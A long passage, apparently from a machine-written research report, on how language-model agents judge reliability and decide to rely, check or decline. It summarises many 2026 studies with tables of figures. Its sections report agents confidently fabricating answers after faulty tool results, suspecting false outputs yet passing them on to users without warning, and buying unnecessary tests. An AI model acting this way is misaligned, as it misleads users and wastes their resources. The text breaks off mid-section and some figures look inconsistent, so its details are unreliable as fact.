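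*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) provides a statistical template for the whole procedure. A single analysis estimates how much variance comes from items, wordings, language models, interactions among these, and repeated calls. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find the largest source of variance before spending money on more runs.

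### What averaging removes

Suppose first that all the unexplained variation in both agents' ratings is independent noise. The cues account for 16% of the variance in agent B's ratings and 78% in agent A's. Averaging ten runs leaves the cues' contribution unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by ten:

R_s for agent B = √(0.16 / (0.16 + 0.84/10)) = 0.81

R_s for agent A = √(0.78 / (0.78 + 0.22/10)) = 0.986

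Matching (G) and predictability (R_e) stay the same, so achievement becomes

r_a for agent B = 1 × 0.67 × 0.81 = 0.54

r_a for agent A = 0.46 × 0.67 × 0.986 = 0.30

Both started at 0.27. Agent B's achievement doubles, while agent A's hardly changes, because all ten runs give too much weight to polish.

If only part of the unexplained variation is noise, the repeatability r predicts the gain:

r_a after n runs = r_a after one run / √(r + (1 − r)/n)

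For the version of agent B in the table, r is 0.70, so averaging ten identical runs raises achievement from 0.27 to 0.27/√0.73 = 0.32. Varying the wording and order across the ten runs also averages out the effects of the prompt. The relevant correlation is then 0.50, and achievement rises to 0.36. Even unlimited runs couldn't raise it above 0.27/√0.50 = 0.38, because the unlisted cues have the same influence in every run and averaging doesn't remove it.

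The proportional gain depends only on r and n, so an evaluator can predict how much averaging would help before checking whether any source is reliable.

For choices, a majority vote takes the place of an average, and it strengthens whatever tendency the agent already has on a particular case. If an agent picks the better source in 60% of runs, a vote over 11 runs picks it about 75% of the time, but if the agent picks it in 40% of runs, the vote picks it about 25% of the time.

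*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares single answers with the majority vote of five samples on the US law school admission test. On an official test with 77 questions, voting left GPT-5's score at 97.4%, because the model repeated its few errors in all five samples. The study concludes that frontier models' errors on the test are deterministic, but its larger set of 1,037 questions doesn't fully support this. On that set, voting raised GPT-5's score from 97.3% to 99.0%. This removed 18 of about 28 errors, so most of the model's mistakes there were noise.

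Essay grading provides a clearer example of errors that repetition doesn't remove. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, normally three times each. Their scores became stable with two calls or fewer, but on three of the four sets of English essays, the averaged scores were still less accurate than those of a second trained human.

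The language models in that study also differed in severity. On the Portuguese essays, their average scores were up to 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, although the models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores. These differences don't affect achievement (r_a), but a change in severity can affect R_s if the provider updates a language model partway through a test. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted the scores, by up to 133 points. An evaluator who mixed ratings from two versions could mistake the shift for erratic judgment.

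### How repeatable are language models?

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg wrote in 1970 that the clinician "lacks the machine's reliability" (quoted in University of Pennsylvania course notes). Language models mostly have that reliability when they judge a fixed text.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* is one of two recent studies involving judgments close to those an agent makes about sources. The researchers sent some prompts again because the original replies came from a pilot. Repeating them changed 7 of GPT-5.5's 1,152 scores, 8 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 12 of Claude Opus 4.5's and none of Gemma 4 26B's. The form of the request had also changed for most of these prompts, so some differences may not have been random. Only prompts reused from the pilot were repeated, so the rate of change per repeated prompt may be higher than these figures suggest.

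*LegalCiteTrust* (2026) tests citations in Chinese legal research reports. Two rounds of scoring by a language model agreed with a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Some language models are less repeatable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models compare each pair of chatbot answers ten times, with identical prompts and a temperature of zero. On one widely used set of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Gemini's changes were concentrated in close calls. About 40% of its verdicts flipped on the items where any did, which implies that roughly one item in eight was affected. An agent's verdicts should therefore vary more than its average flip rate suggests when it compares two similar sources.

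Setting the temperature to zero reduces inconsistency more in some language models than in others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Both are older, small language models, and the test had just 29 questions.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) show in *Reliability without Validity* that repeatability is a poor guide to accuracy. They tested 21 language models as judges of chatbot answers and measured repeatability for 16 of them. The table compares three of the 16. The figures for self-agreement and position bias come from a set of everyday questions, and those for accuracy come from a harder set with objectively correct answers.

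| Language model | Agreement with itself | Position bias (distance from an even split) | Accuracy (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19.2 points | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.5 points | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.8 points | 0.84 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 16 models and one of the least accurate. Repeating its judgments would not remove its preference for one position, but averaging them over both presentation orders would cancel much of it.

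Across the 16 language models, average self-agreement was 0.94 on the everyday questions and 0.91 on the harder ones. If these figures behave like the correlation r, noise alone would lower R_s only to about √0.91 = 0.95, and unlimited averaging would raise achievement by no more than about 5% of its value. An R_s as low as 0.40 from such a judge would therefore mostly reflect systematic use of cues rather than noise. This conclusion holds for judgments of fixed text at a temperature of zero with reasoning switched off, the conditions Norman and colleagues used. An agent that reasons at length and searches the live web probably varies more.

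### Small changes in the question

Language models can respond consistently to the same prompt and still react strongly to small changes in it. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, compared them with people on two classic economics problems: how much to bid in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, and how much stock to order before demand is known. According to Nanyang Technological University's summary of the study, *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, the models varied far less than people when a scenario stayed the same, but often reacted more sharply when it changed slightly. A test that only repeats identical prompts would miss that sensitivity.

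How much prompt wording affects a model's scores depends on the task. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), Gemini 2.5's index of variation between prompts ranged from 0.03 to 0.29 when it scored text, but exceeded 1 in every test where it scored images. In Sunkavalli's study, rewording the grading instructions barely changed which language models graded the Portuguese essays most severely, but considerably changed the models' order of severity on the English essays.

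In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the uncertainty in the average score, while the choice of language model as judge accounted for 43.8%. These shares can't be applied directly to R_s, because R_s depends on single items and the shares describe an average over 141 items. Averaging mostly cancels out random variation between repeated calls, which Messing notes is large for single items.

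Another option is to average across different language models. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), language models from seven providers scored the same calls on several qualities. On average, only 34.4% of the variance in the scores reflected differences between the calls. The rest came from the language models, including differences in how they scored particular calls. Averaging across models can reduce errors specific to one model, which would persist across repeated runs of that model, but it can't remove errors the models share. For example, Song and colleagues' 12 search agents mostly favoured the same websites, so a panel of them would too.

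### Consistent trust, consistent bias

In *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025; published in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A* in 2026), Lerman and Dover tested how five language models judge people. They used five scenarios, including lending money to a small-business owner, choosing a babysitter and donating to the founder of a charity. Each scenario had 144 profiles of people, and each model judged every profile 12 times, for a total of 43,200 runs. About 1,000 people took part in a comparison.

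The analysis tests whether trust depends on three qualities from research on human trust: competence, benevolence (meaning well towards others) and integrity. Both people and language models favoured those who seemed to have these qualities, but the models did so more rigidly, according to the Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026). It says that people form an overall impression, while AI scores each quality separately, almost like columns in a spreadsheet.

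Part of this contrast may arise because the twelve runs all come from one language model, while the thousand people each weight the cues differently. A regression that pools those people will fit badly even if each is perfectly consistent. Sunkavalli's results also suggest that language models aren't always so compartmentalised. When the models scored several qualities of an essay in one call, an overall impression affected all the scores, as happens with human graders. Scoring each quality in a separate call halved the effect.

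Lerman and Dover also found that age, religion and gender affected the language models' decisions, especially about loans and donations, even when everything else in the profile was the same. The models often favoured older people, though in some cases they favoured younger people. Gender mattered only for certain models and scenarios. Dover describes the biases as more systematic and predictable than people's, and sometimes stronger.

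The study measures cue weights and how well they predict trust, but it can't measure G or achievement because the borrowers are invented and have no repayment outcomes. Its regressions also use each language model's own ratings of a person's qualities. A good fit therefore shows that a model's trust can be predicted from its ratings, even if those ratings are wrong.

An invented example shows why greater consistency can make such a bias worse. Suppose that competence predicts repayment with a weight of 0.5 and that age has no validity. A language model gives competence a weight of 0.4 and age a weight of 0.3, and the remaining variation in its decisions is noise. Its G is 0.8 and its R_s is 0.5. Two equally competent people apply for a loan, one a standard deviation older than average and the other a standard deviation younger.

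| | One run | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement, r_a | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Chance that the older applicant gets the larger loan | 69% | 94% |

In a single run, the younger applicant gets the larger loan nearly a third of the time because of noise. Averaging over runs removes most of this noise, so the younger applicant almost always gets the smaller loan. The decisions also become more accurate overall, because they reflect competence more closely, so an evaluator who tracked only accuracy would record an improvement.

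## From a reliability judgment to a decision to rely, check or decline

Achievement (r_a) doesn't change when every rating is too high or too low by the same amount, but that error matters once the agent acts on a rating. To decide whether to use a ferry timetable as it stands, check it with the operator or leave it out of the plan, the agent has to know how often the source is right, not only that it is more reliable than another source.

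### What correlation misses

Weather forecasts can have the same fault, for example by being five degrees too warm every day. The meteorologist Allan Murphy developed a skill score that counts such errors. It compares a judge's average squared error with that of a lazy judge who gives every case the true average. A perfect judge scores 1, the lazy judge scores 0, and there is no lower limit. With r for achievement and s for a standard deviation, the score is

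skill = r² − (r − s_judgment/s_outcome)² − (difference in means/s_outcome)²

The first term, the squared correlation, is the highest score possible given the agent's ranking of the sources. Murphy and Epstein (1989) therefore treat it as a measure of potential rather than actual skill in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*. The second term penalizes ratings that vary too much or too little, and the third penalizes ratings that are too high or too low overall.

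Suppose that the true reliability of a set of sources has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.20. An agent's ratings have a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and they correlate with the truth at 0.6, slightly better than the human average of 0.55. Then

skill = 0.6² − (0.6 − 0.05/0.20)² − (0.20/0.20)² = 0.36 − 0.12 − 1 = −0.76

The agent ranks the sources fairly well, but its typical error is 0.27. Rating every source 0.70 would have lowered that error to 0.20.

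Most of the loss comes from overrating. Subtracting 0.20 from every rating would raise the score to 0.24. The remaining penalty is for spread, and here the ideal is not the true spread of 0.20 but 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12, because a judge who is often wrong should stay closer to the average. A straight line corrects both faults:

corrected rating = 0.70 + 2.4 × (rating − 0.90)

A fitted line changes a rating of 0.95 to 0.82 and one of 0.85 to 0.58. It keeps the sources in the same order and raises the score to 0.36. An evaluator needs checked outcomes to fit the line, and the line may stop working when the agent moves to a different kind of source.

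Stewart and Lusk (1994), in *7 Components of Judgmental Forecasting Skill*, combined Murphy's score with the lens model. Two of their components are the penalties for spread and for overall level. The other five are matching (G) and two parts each of predictability (R_e) and consistency (R_s). Dividing R_s is useful for agents because it distinguishes an agent that acquires information unreliably, misreading a source's record on some pages, from one that processes it unreliably, reading the record correctly but weighting it differently each time.

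### When a check is worth its cost

A later essay by Murphy (1993), *What is a good forecast?*, separates the quality of a forecast from its value, meaning the benefit to someone who acts on it. Value depends on costs. Suppose that acting on a wrong report costs 10 and that a check costs 1 and catches every error. If the source is right with probability p, relying on it unchecked costs 10 × (1 − p) on average. The agent should therefore check whenever

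10 × (1 − p) > 1, which means p < 0.9

In general, the threshold is 1 minus the cost of a check divided by the cost of an error.

Suppose that a source is right 70% of the time but the agent believes it is right 95% of the time. The agent expects a loss of 0.5 from relying on the source and 1 from checking, so it skips the check. The true expected loss from relying is 3, so each use loses 2 more on average than checking would. If the agent had estimated 85% instead, it would still have overrated the source, but it would have checked and lost nothing by the error. Overrating a source does harm only when it moves the estimate above the threshold for relying.

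The agent with the skill score of −0.76 has an average rating of 0.90, so it rates about half of all sources above the threshold and accepts them unchecked. If its ratings follow a bell curve, those sources are right about 80% of the time, and the agent's average cost over all sources is about 1.5. Checking everything would cost 1. With corrected ratings, the agent would skip the check for only one source in twenty, and its average cost would be 0.98. Calibration prevents a large loss, but the agent's ability to rank sources saves almost nothing because so few are reliable enough to use unchecked. If a check cost 3, the threshold would be 0.7, in the middle of the range. Checking everything or checking nothing would then cost 3, and the corrected ratings would lower the cost to 2.5.

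Many checks reveal an error without supplying the right answer. Suppose that declining, which leaves the agent without an answer, carries a loss of 4. Checking then has an expected loss of 1 + 4 × (1 − p), because the agent has to decline whenever the check finds an error. The agent minimizes its expected loss by relying on sources with p above 0.83, checking those between 0.25 and 0.83, and declining the rest.

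An agent can also test a source or collaborator before giving it any work. The *value of information* from a test is the amount by which it lowers the expected loss from later decisions. It is zero if every possible result leads to the same action. If a collaborator was right 6 times out of 10, its expected accuracy under a uniform prior is 7/12, or 58%. One more trial would move that to 62% or 54%. Both are far below 0.9, so the agent will check the collaborator's work in either case, and the trial has no value even though it would improve the agent's estimate.

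### Seven language models in 324 collaborations

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether language models make such decisions well. They wrote 324 scenarios in 23 categories, such as resolving conflicting advice, allocating review time and replacing a partner. In each scenario, the model makes three decisions in a row. The prompt includes how often partners succeed, how they may change and the cost of every action and failure, so the best action at each stage can be calculated.

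In one scenario, an agent assigns a small job of type X, then a job of type Y, then a large job of type X. It can delegate each job to a partner for free or pay for a backup that always succeeds. There is a 70% chance that the partner is good at X and succeeds on 90% of X jobs; otherwise it succeeds on 30%. A software update after the first job may change the partner's ability at X. Failure on the last job costs 12, and the backup for that job costs 3.5.

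If the partner succeeded at the first job, its chance of success on the last is 73.5%. Delegating then costs 12 × 0.265 = 3.18 on average, less than the backup. If it failed, its chance is 51% and delegating costs 5.88 on average, so the agent should pay for the backup. The result of the Y job should not affect this decision, because the partner's ability at Y is unrelated to its ability at X. Delegating the first job therefore also tests the partner, and the information gained is worth 0.23, because without it the agent would have to buy the backup for the last job.

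| Language model | All three decisions optimal | Unnecessary tests (32 scenarios) | Unnecessary tests with no value before the fee | Useful tests skipped (42 scenarios) | Paid a little more at first in order to learn (15 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 15 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
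| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was close to optimal. DeepSeek's and Qwen's scores somewhat understate their judgment, because an answer in an unusable format ended the scenario and counted as an error.

The columns on testing come from 74 scenarios in which the model could test one of two partners before one of them might be replaced. In 32 of these scenarios, the best choice was to test neither, but the seven models bought 108 tests in them. Of those tests, 61 had no value even before the fee, because no result could have improved a later decision. The other 47 had some value, but less than the fee. For example, a trial of a junior source for an archive cost 0.30 and saved 0.046 in later losses, and every model except Sol bought it.

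Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories to see whether a change in the evidence, or in how it arose, changed a model's choice. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek changed their choice exactly when they should have in all 36 pairs, but both choices in a pair were optimal in only 35 pairs for Gemini, 31 for Sonnet and 34 for DeepSeek. In one pair, a partner working under a basic contract had either passed or failed a quality check. The best choice was to keep the basic contract after a pass and pay for a performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet correctly bought more protection after a failure than after a pass, but they bought too much both times, choosing the performance contract after a pass and an even more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure.

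This mismatch appeared in only 20 of the 252 combinations of model and pair. A test like the record swap described earlier can't detect it, because such a test measures only how far a choice moves, and a model that always chooses one level of protection too many would pass.

Some models that bought too many tests also missed chances to learn from the outcome of relying on a single adviser. In a route-planning scenario, reserving the routes of two advisers cost slightly less at first than relying on one (1.837 against 1.860). Over three rounds, relying on one cost less (8.68 against 9.28), because the outcome showed whether that adviser was reliable. With both routes reserved, the agent learned only that at least one had worked. Sonnet chose the option that was better in the long run in only one of 15 such scenarios. Yet in seven matched scenarios where the same information came from a paid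 audit, it bought the audit every time.

Models also supported the wrong partner. In an assembly task, support would raise one partner's success rate from 55% to 77.5% and another's from 69% to 84.75%, for the same fee. Sonnet chose the first partner, whose success rate would improve more. Supporting the second led to a lower total cost (12.4 against 14.3) because that partner mattered more to the later work.

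Chu and Huang repeated the test on 24 specialised scenarios, this time giving the models the exact probabilities of the partner's hidden states. If poor estimates of reliability were the main problem, this should have fixed most of the errors. Of the 396 decisions with matching histories and valid answers, 18 improved and 10 got worse. Haiku corrected six errors and made five new ones. Qwen went from 12 fully optimal scenarios to 20, but only two of its matched valid decisions improved, so most of the gain must have come from other changes, including more answers in a usable format. Each scenario ran once per condition, so some of the changes in both directions may be ordinary variation between runs.

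The results suggest that several models go wrong when they turn an estimate of reliability into an action. However, the results come from artificial cases in which the prompt supplies the costs and success rates that a working agent has to estimate.

### Noticing a faulty tool result

A working agent may also get no hint that anything is wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) inserted faults into 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. It tested six language models in 1,920 trials. Another language model, which wasn't told where the faults were, judged from each agent's text whether the agent treated the result as a problem.

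Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the right format. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detected faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded. The three models with extended reasoning noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary versions, but they changed their next action more often and recovered about equally often.

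In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared ten newer models at the same points in e-commerce workflows. Each model took over a half-finished task in which an earlier tool result was correct, plausibly wrong or openly missing. A plausibly wrong result might record a user who watches local football as interested in blockchain because one video mentioned it.

| Earlier tool result | Tasks completed correctly (range over ten models) |
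|---|---|
| Correct | 72–83% |
| Openly missing | 51–56% |
| Plausible but wrong | 28–40% |

The models noticed the plausible errors and tried to do something about them in 21% to 34% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate and GPT-5.5 the second highest. This measure is stricter than Kraishan's because it requires a remedial step. Even when a model noticed an error, it completed only 39% of tasks if it didn't call the original tool again and 66% if it did. Some agents recovered the right value and then replaced it with a guess.

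How agents respond to a fault depends heavily on its kind. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports that, in 2,100 runs with injected faults, four agents gave a confident wrong answer 38% of the time when a tool returned incomplete data, but 15% when it denied access. One agent added up half of the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

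These failures to notice can occur even when an agent weighs the cues correctly. If a wrong value looks exactly like a right one, the result contains no valid cue, and predictability (R_e) is low. Only a further query can supply one. Under the checking rule, whether to make that query depends on how often tools fail silently. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research databases with queries containing plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed filter. Eleven ignored at least one mistake and returned an ordinary-looking result, in the worst case a count 691 times too large.

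### Giving up a correct answer

The clearest sign of over-reliance would be an agent that knows the answer but adopts a tool's wrong one instead. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this for 14 language models in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They replaced the answers in web search results with plausible false ones, put false claims into summaries from another language model, and altered the numbers that a code-running tool returned. Their override rate is how often a model adopted the false content on items it could answer correctly without the tool.

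| Tool | False content adopted, all items | False content adopted, items the model could answer alone (override rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another language model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted about half of the false answers, with override rates between 33% and 40%.

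As with the reliable peer that was suddenly wrong, following the tool can be reasonable from the agent's point of view. Suppose a code tool is right 99% of the time, and an agent doing arithmetic alone is right 94% of the time. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the odds are (0.99 × 0.06) / (0.01 × 0.94), or about 6 to 1, that the tool is right. The agent will usually gain by following it. The same goes for search on recent events, where an agent's memory may be out of date.

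This defence doesn't cover every case. Models adopted 24.5% of code results that were wrong by a factor of 2 to 101, which a rough estimate would expose. They also adopted 12.6% of search answers that were unrelated to the question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, a fact that no recent event can change, but several abandoned that answer after receiving altered search results.

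The channel itself also affected whether models adopted the false numbers. Six models adopted 40.2% of them when they came from a tool call, but 1.8% when a user supplied them in the prompt. The two situations differ in more than the label, because an agent that calls a tool has already handed the calculation over to it.

Naturally occurring errors may do less damage than planted ones. In *ToolGate* (2026), a study of an agent that answers questions about images, a wrong tool result overturned a correct answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). The agent could still see the image, which may have helped it keep its correct answer. The figure is rough because another language model decided which results were wrong, and two rounds of its labelling disagreed on at least one label in 35% of cases.

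### Doubt that doesn't reach the answer

Agents often suspect a false result and pass it on anyway. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models adopted a false number from the code tool. The models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs, and wrote down the correct value in 73% and 64%. But across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false search or code results included a warning to the user.

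Dip and colleagues tested what happens when the agent has good evidence of a fault. Their agents asked a database how many of 400 records met certain conditions, and the database returned wrong counts without signalling an error. Checking whether related counts add up exposes many such faults. If 90 records are blue, the number made of steel and the number not made of steel must add up to 90. If the database ignores the condition about steel, it returns 90 for both, and the total is 180. Software around the agent ran these extra queries and issued a warning when the counts didn't add up.

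| Language model | Wrong answers, no warning | Wrong answers, with warning | Wrong answers, with warning and permission to say "cannot be determined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models (average) | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% |

The open models responded to the warning by lowering their stated confidence from 1.00 on tasks without faults to 0.43, but they still reported the number in most cases. Permission to give no answer greatly reduced wrong answers on average, although the rate still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. These agents behaved as if they couldn't decline until the prompt allowed it. With a general prompt to be cautious but no evidence from the extra queries, 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

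GPT-5.6 Sol's results help reconcile the two kinds of study. It performed nearly optimally when Chu and Huang gave it the odds, but it gave more wrong answers than any other GPT-5.6 model when a tool failed without notice. A warning removed most of these errors. Sol seems to go wrong by treating results without a warning as correct, whereas Terra and Luna kept reporting numbers despite good reason to doubt them.

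### Which models rely too much, and which too little

An agent over-relies if it relies when checking or declining would have been better under the checking rule, and under-relies if it checks or declines when relying would have been better. Experiments that only give agents false results can reveal over-reliance but not under-reliance, so the large amount of evidence for over-reliance partly reflects what researchers chose to test.

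Models sometimes rely too little on their tools. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters that solve mathematics problems with a code tool. In 40% to 60% of the cases where a model got a problem wrong, its own reasoning had contradicted the tool's result, and it sided with its own reasoning in more than half of these conflicts. In every combination of model and problem set, at least 15% of the errors came from ignoring a correct tool result. In one example, the tool returned the right answer, 17, but the model answered 18.

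Overconfidence could produce the same fault in agents that delegate, because an agent that overrates its own ability will see too little reason to accept help. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that every model tested kept overestimating its own ability after repeated failures, though several Claude models reduced the error substantially.

General-purpose models seem less prone to ignoring good results. When the tools in Yang and colleagues' study returned correct output, six models answered 94.2% of the search questions and 99.8% of the arithmetic problems correctly, so ignoring good results can have caused few errors. But a prompt can push a model from accepting bad results to ignoring good ones. When Dip and colleagues told the three GPT-5.6 models to run the consistency check themselves, wrong answers under silent faults fell to 4.5%. Correct answers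 on tasks without faults also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because the models mostly refused to give a number.

A single badly chosen cue can make an agent both too trusting and too hesitant. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026), language models classified suspicious network traffic using several tools, some of whose outputs the researchers had corrupted. When the models followed a corrupted result, 95% of their explanations cited the number of tools that agreed. When they declined to decide, 94% cited disagreement between the tools, even where three out of four agreed. Counting votes led the models to accept corrupted results that had the most votes, and to decline when a corrupted output was the only one that disagreed.

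| Language model | Evidence of over-reliance | Evidence of under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% wrong counts under silent faults | Correct on 29.2% of fault-free tasks when told to run the check itself |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Adopted about half of the false search answers | 29 unnecessary tests in 32 scenarios |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Confident wrong answers in 19% of runs with faults; skipped 8 of 42 useful tests | 21 unnecessary tests in 32 scenarios |
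| Gemini Flash | Version 3.7 adopted 41% of false search answers, but 8% of false code results | Version 3.8 bought 26 unnecessary tests in 32 scenarios |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Adopted 83% of false search answers and 60% of false code results | Not measured |
| Open mathematics models | Not measured | At least 15% of errors came from ignoring a correct tool result |

Sonnet's two entries come from different tasks, and together they show that it can't be described simply as trusting or suspicious. It accepted false search results when it could have looked further, and it paid for tests when the rules it was given showed that they would not help. Making it less trusting in general would reduce the first error but could easily increase the second.

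## Choosing a remedy that fits the fault

A general instruction to trust less, or more, does not address the cause of an agent's errors. The agent may have the wrong weights, fail to use a cue it recognises, rely on an invalid cue or apply its weights inconsistently. Sometimes the cues are too weak for any judge to be accurate. A remedy for one fault can also make another worse. For example, averaging repeated runs helps an erratic agent but makes a biased agent's errors more consistent.

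### Wrong weights: information about the task

Psychologists have tried three kinds of feedback to correct how people weight cues. Outcome feedback gives the right answer after each judgment. Cognitive feedback describes the judge's weights, and task information describes the true relations between the cues and the criterion. Karelaia and Hogarth compared the gains in G·R_s, the product of matching and consistency, after about 100 practice cases on average.

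| Feedback | G·R_s at the start | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Outcomes | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| The judge's own weights | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Information about the task | 0.35 | 0.35 |

People who received task information gained the most, but they started lowest, so they had the most room to improve. After Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for the starting level and other features of the tasks, task information still added about 0.1 to G·R_s. Outcome and cognitive feedback had no detectable effect. In the same analysis, no kind of feedback significantly improved achievement.

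It is unclear how far this applies to language models, because nobody appears to have compared the three kinds of feedback on them. Task information might help most with models that use valid cues in the wrong direction, as most of the post-trained models Laubrock tested did with short chats.

Cao and colleagues tried something close to task information. They had language models judge pairs of answers with a rubric that listed the six attributes with the largest weights in a formula fitted to the reference labels. The rubric made Qwen3.5-4B more accurate, but the weights inferred from the model's choices moved further from the target. An agent's score can therefore improve without its weights improving.

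### Setting the weights outside the language model

An evaluator can also take the weighting away from the language model. Cao and colleagues had each model compare attributes, then combined its comparisons using fitted weights. All 21 models agreed more often with the reference labels under this method. For four of the models, they compared it with fine-tuning, which trains the model itself on the labels.

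| Language model | Unchanged | Fine-tuned, 256 labels per dataset | Fitted weights, 256 labels per dataset | Fine-tuned, all labels | Fitted weights, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 72.0% |

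With few labels, fitted weights did better than fine-tuning in every model. Cao and colleagues suggest this is because a label shows which answer is better, but not which attribute the model misjudged or gave the wrong weight. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better in the three Qwen models. With only 32 labels per dataset, the fitted weights made two of the four models slightly less accurate than before.

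To apply this method to sources, the agent would report each site's record, evidence and independence separately, and a program would combine the reports. Cao and colleagues tested 87 attributes in both orders, which took 174 calls for each pair of answers. Five cues would take ten. The evaluator would also need outcomes for the kind of source the agent will meet, since the best weights vary. The preferred answers tended to be wordier in one of Cao and colleagues' datasets and less wordy in another.

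Sometimes a language model's internal states contain the right information but its answers don't reflect it, as Laubrock found with the chat messages. An evaluator with access to those states can fit a regression to them and ignore the answers. *BoRP* (2026) describes a system that grades conversations this way and needs about 700 expert-labelled samples, whereas specialised judge models train on more than 100,000.

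### Recognised cues left unused

An agent that can already name the source with the better record may still need help using that record. *What Counts as Evidence?* tested what might help by giving three Qwen models the 500 scenarios about conflicting observers, with extra text inserted just before the final question. One version added irrelevant text. Another restated the relevant facts in prose, including each observer's record. A third arranged the same facts in a ledger, and a fourth added a general rule to the ledger.

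The table shows how much swapping the observers' records changed the models' choices, in percentage points.

| Text before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts made the two larger models use the records more, even though the same records appeared earlier in the prompt. Arranging the facts in a ledger made no clear difference. Adding the rule had the largest effect, 39.2 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 47.2 in Qwen3.6-27B.

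The rule gave no numerical weights and didn't favour either answer. It told the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened. It warned against counting repeated reports as separate evidence and relying on the order of the text. The researchers never tested the rule without the ledger, so its effect may depend on the restated facts.

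The rule barely changed the 9B model's use of the records, although the model could pick out the better record 86% of the time when asked. The rule did affect its response to whether reports had separate origins, which rose from 36 points with the ledger to 58 with the rule. For such a model, it may be safer to compute reputations in a separate program or have the agent profile its sources before it sees their new claims.

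The added text also had side effects. In Qwen3.5-27B, the influence of text order fell from 42 points to 2, though irrelevant text alone reduced it to 16. Repeating a report had made almost no difference in the original prompt, but now it made the model less likely to accept the report, by 26 points with the facts in prose and 17 with the rule. A second messenger relaying the same observation had 14 points of influence with the rule, up from 7 in the original prompt, despite the warning about repeated reports.

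A larger swap effect isn't necessarily better, so before adopting such a rule, an evaluator should test it on sources with known outcomes and measure its effect on the other cues too.

### Invalid cues: repetition

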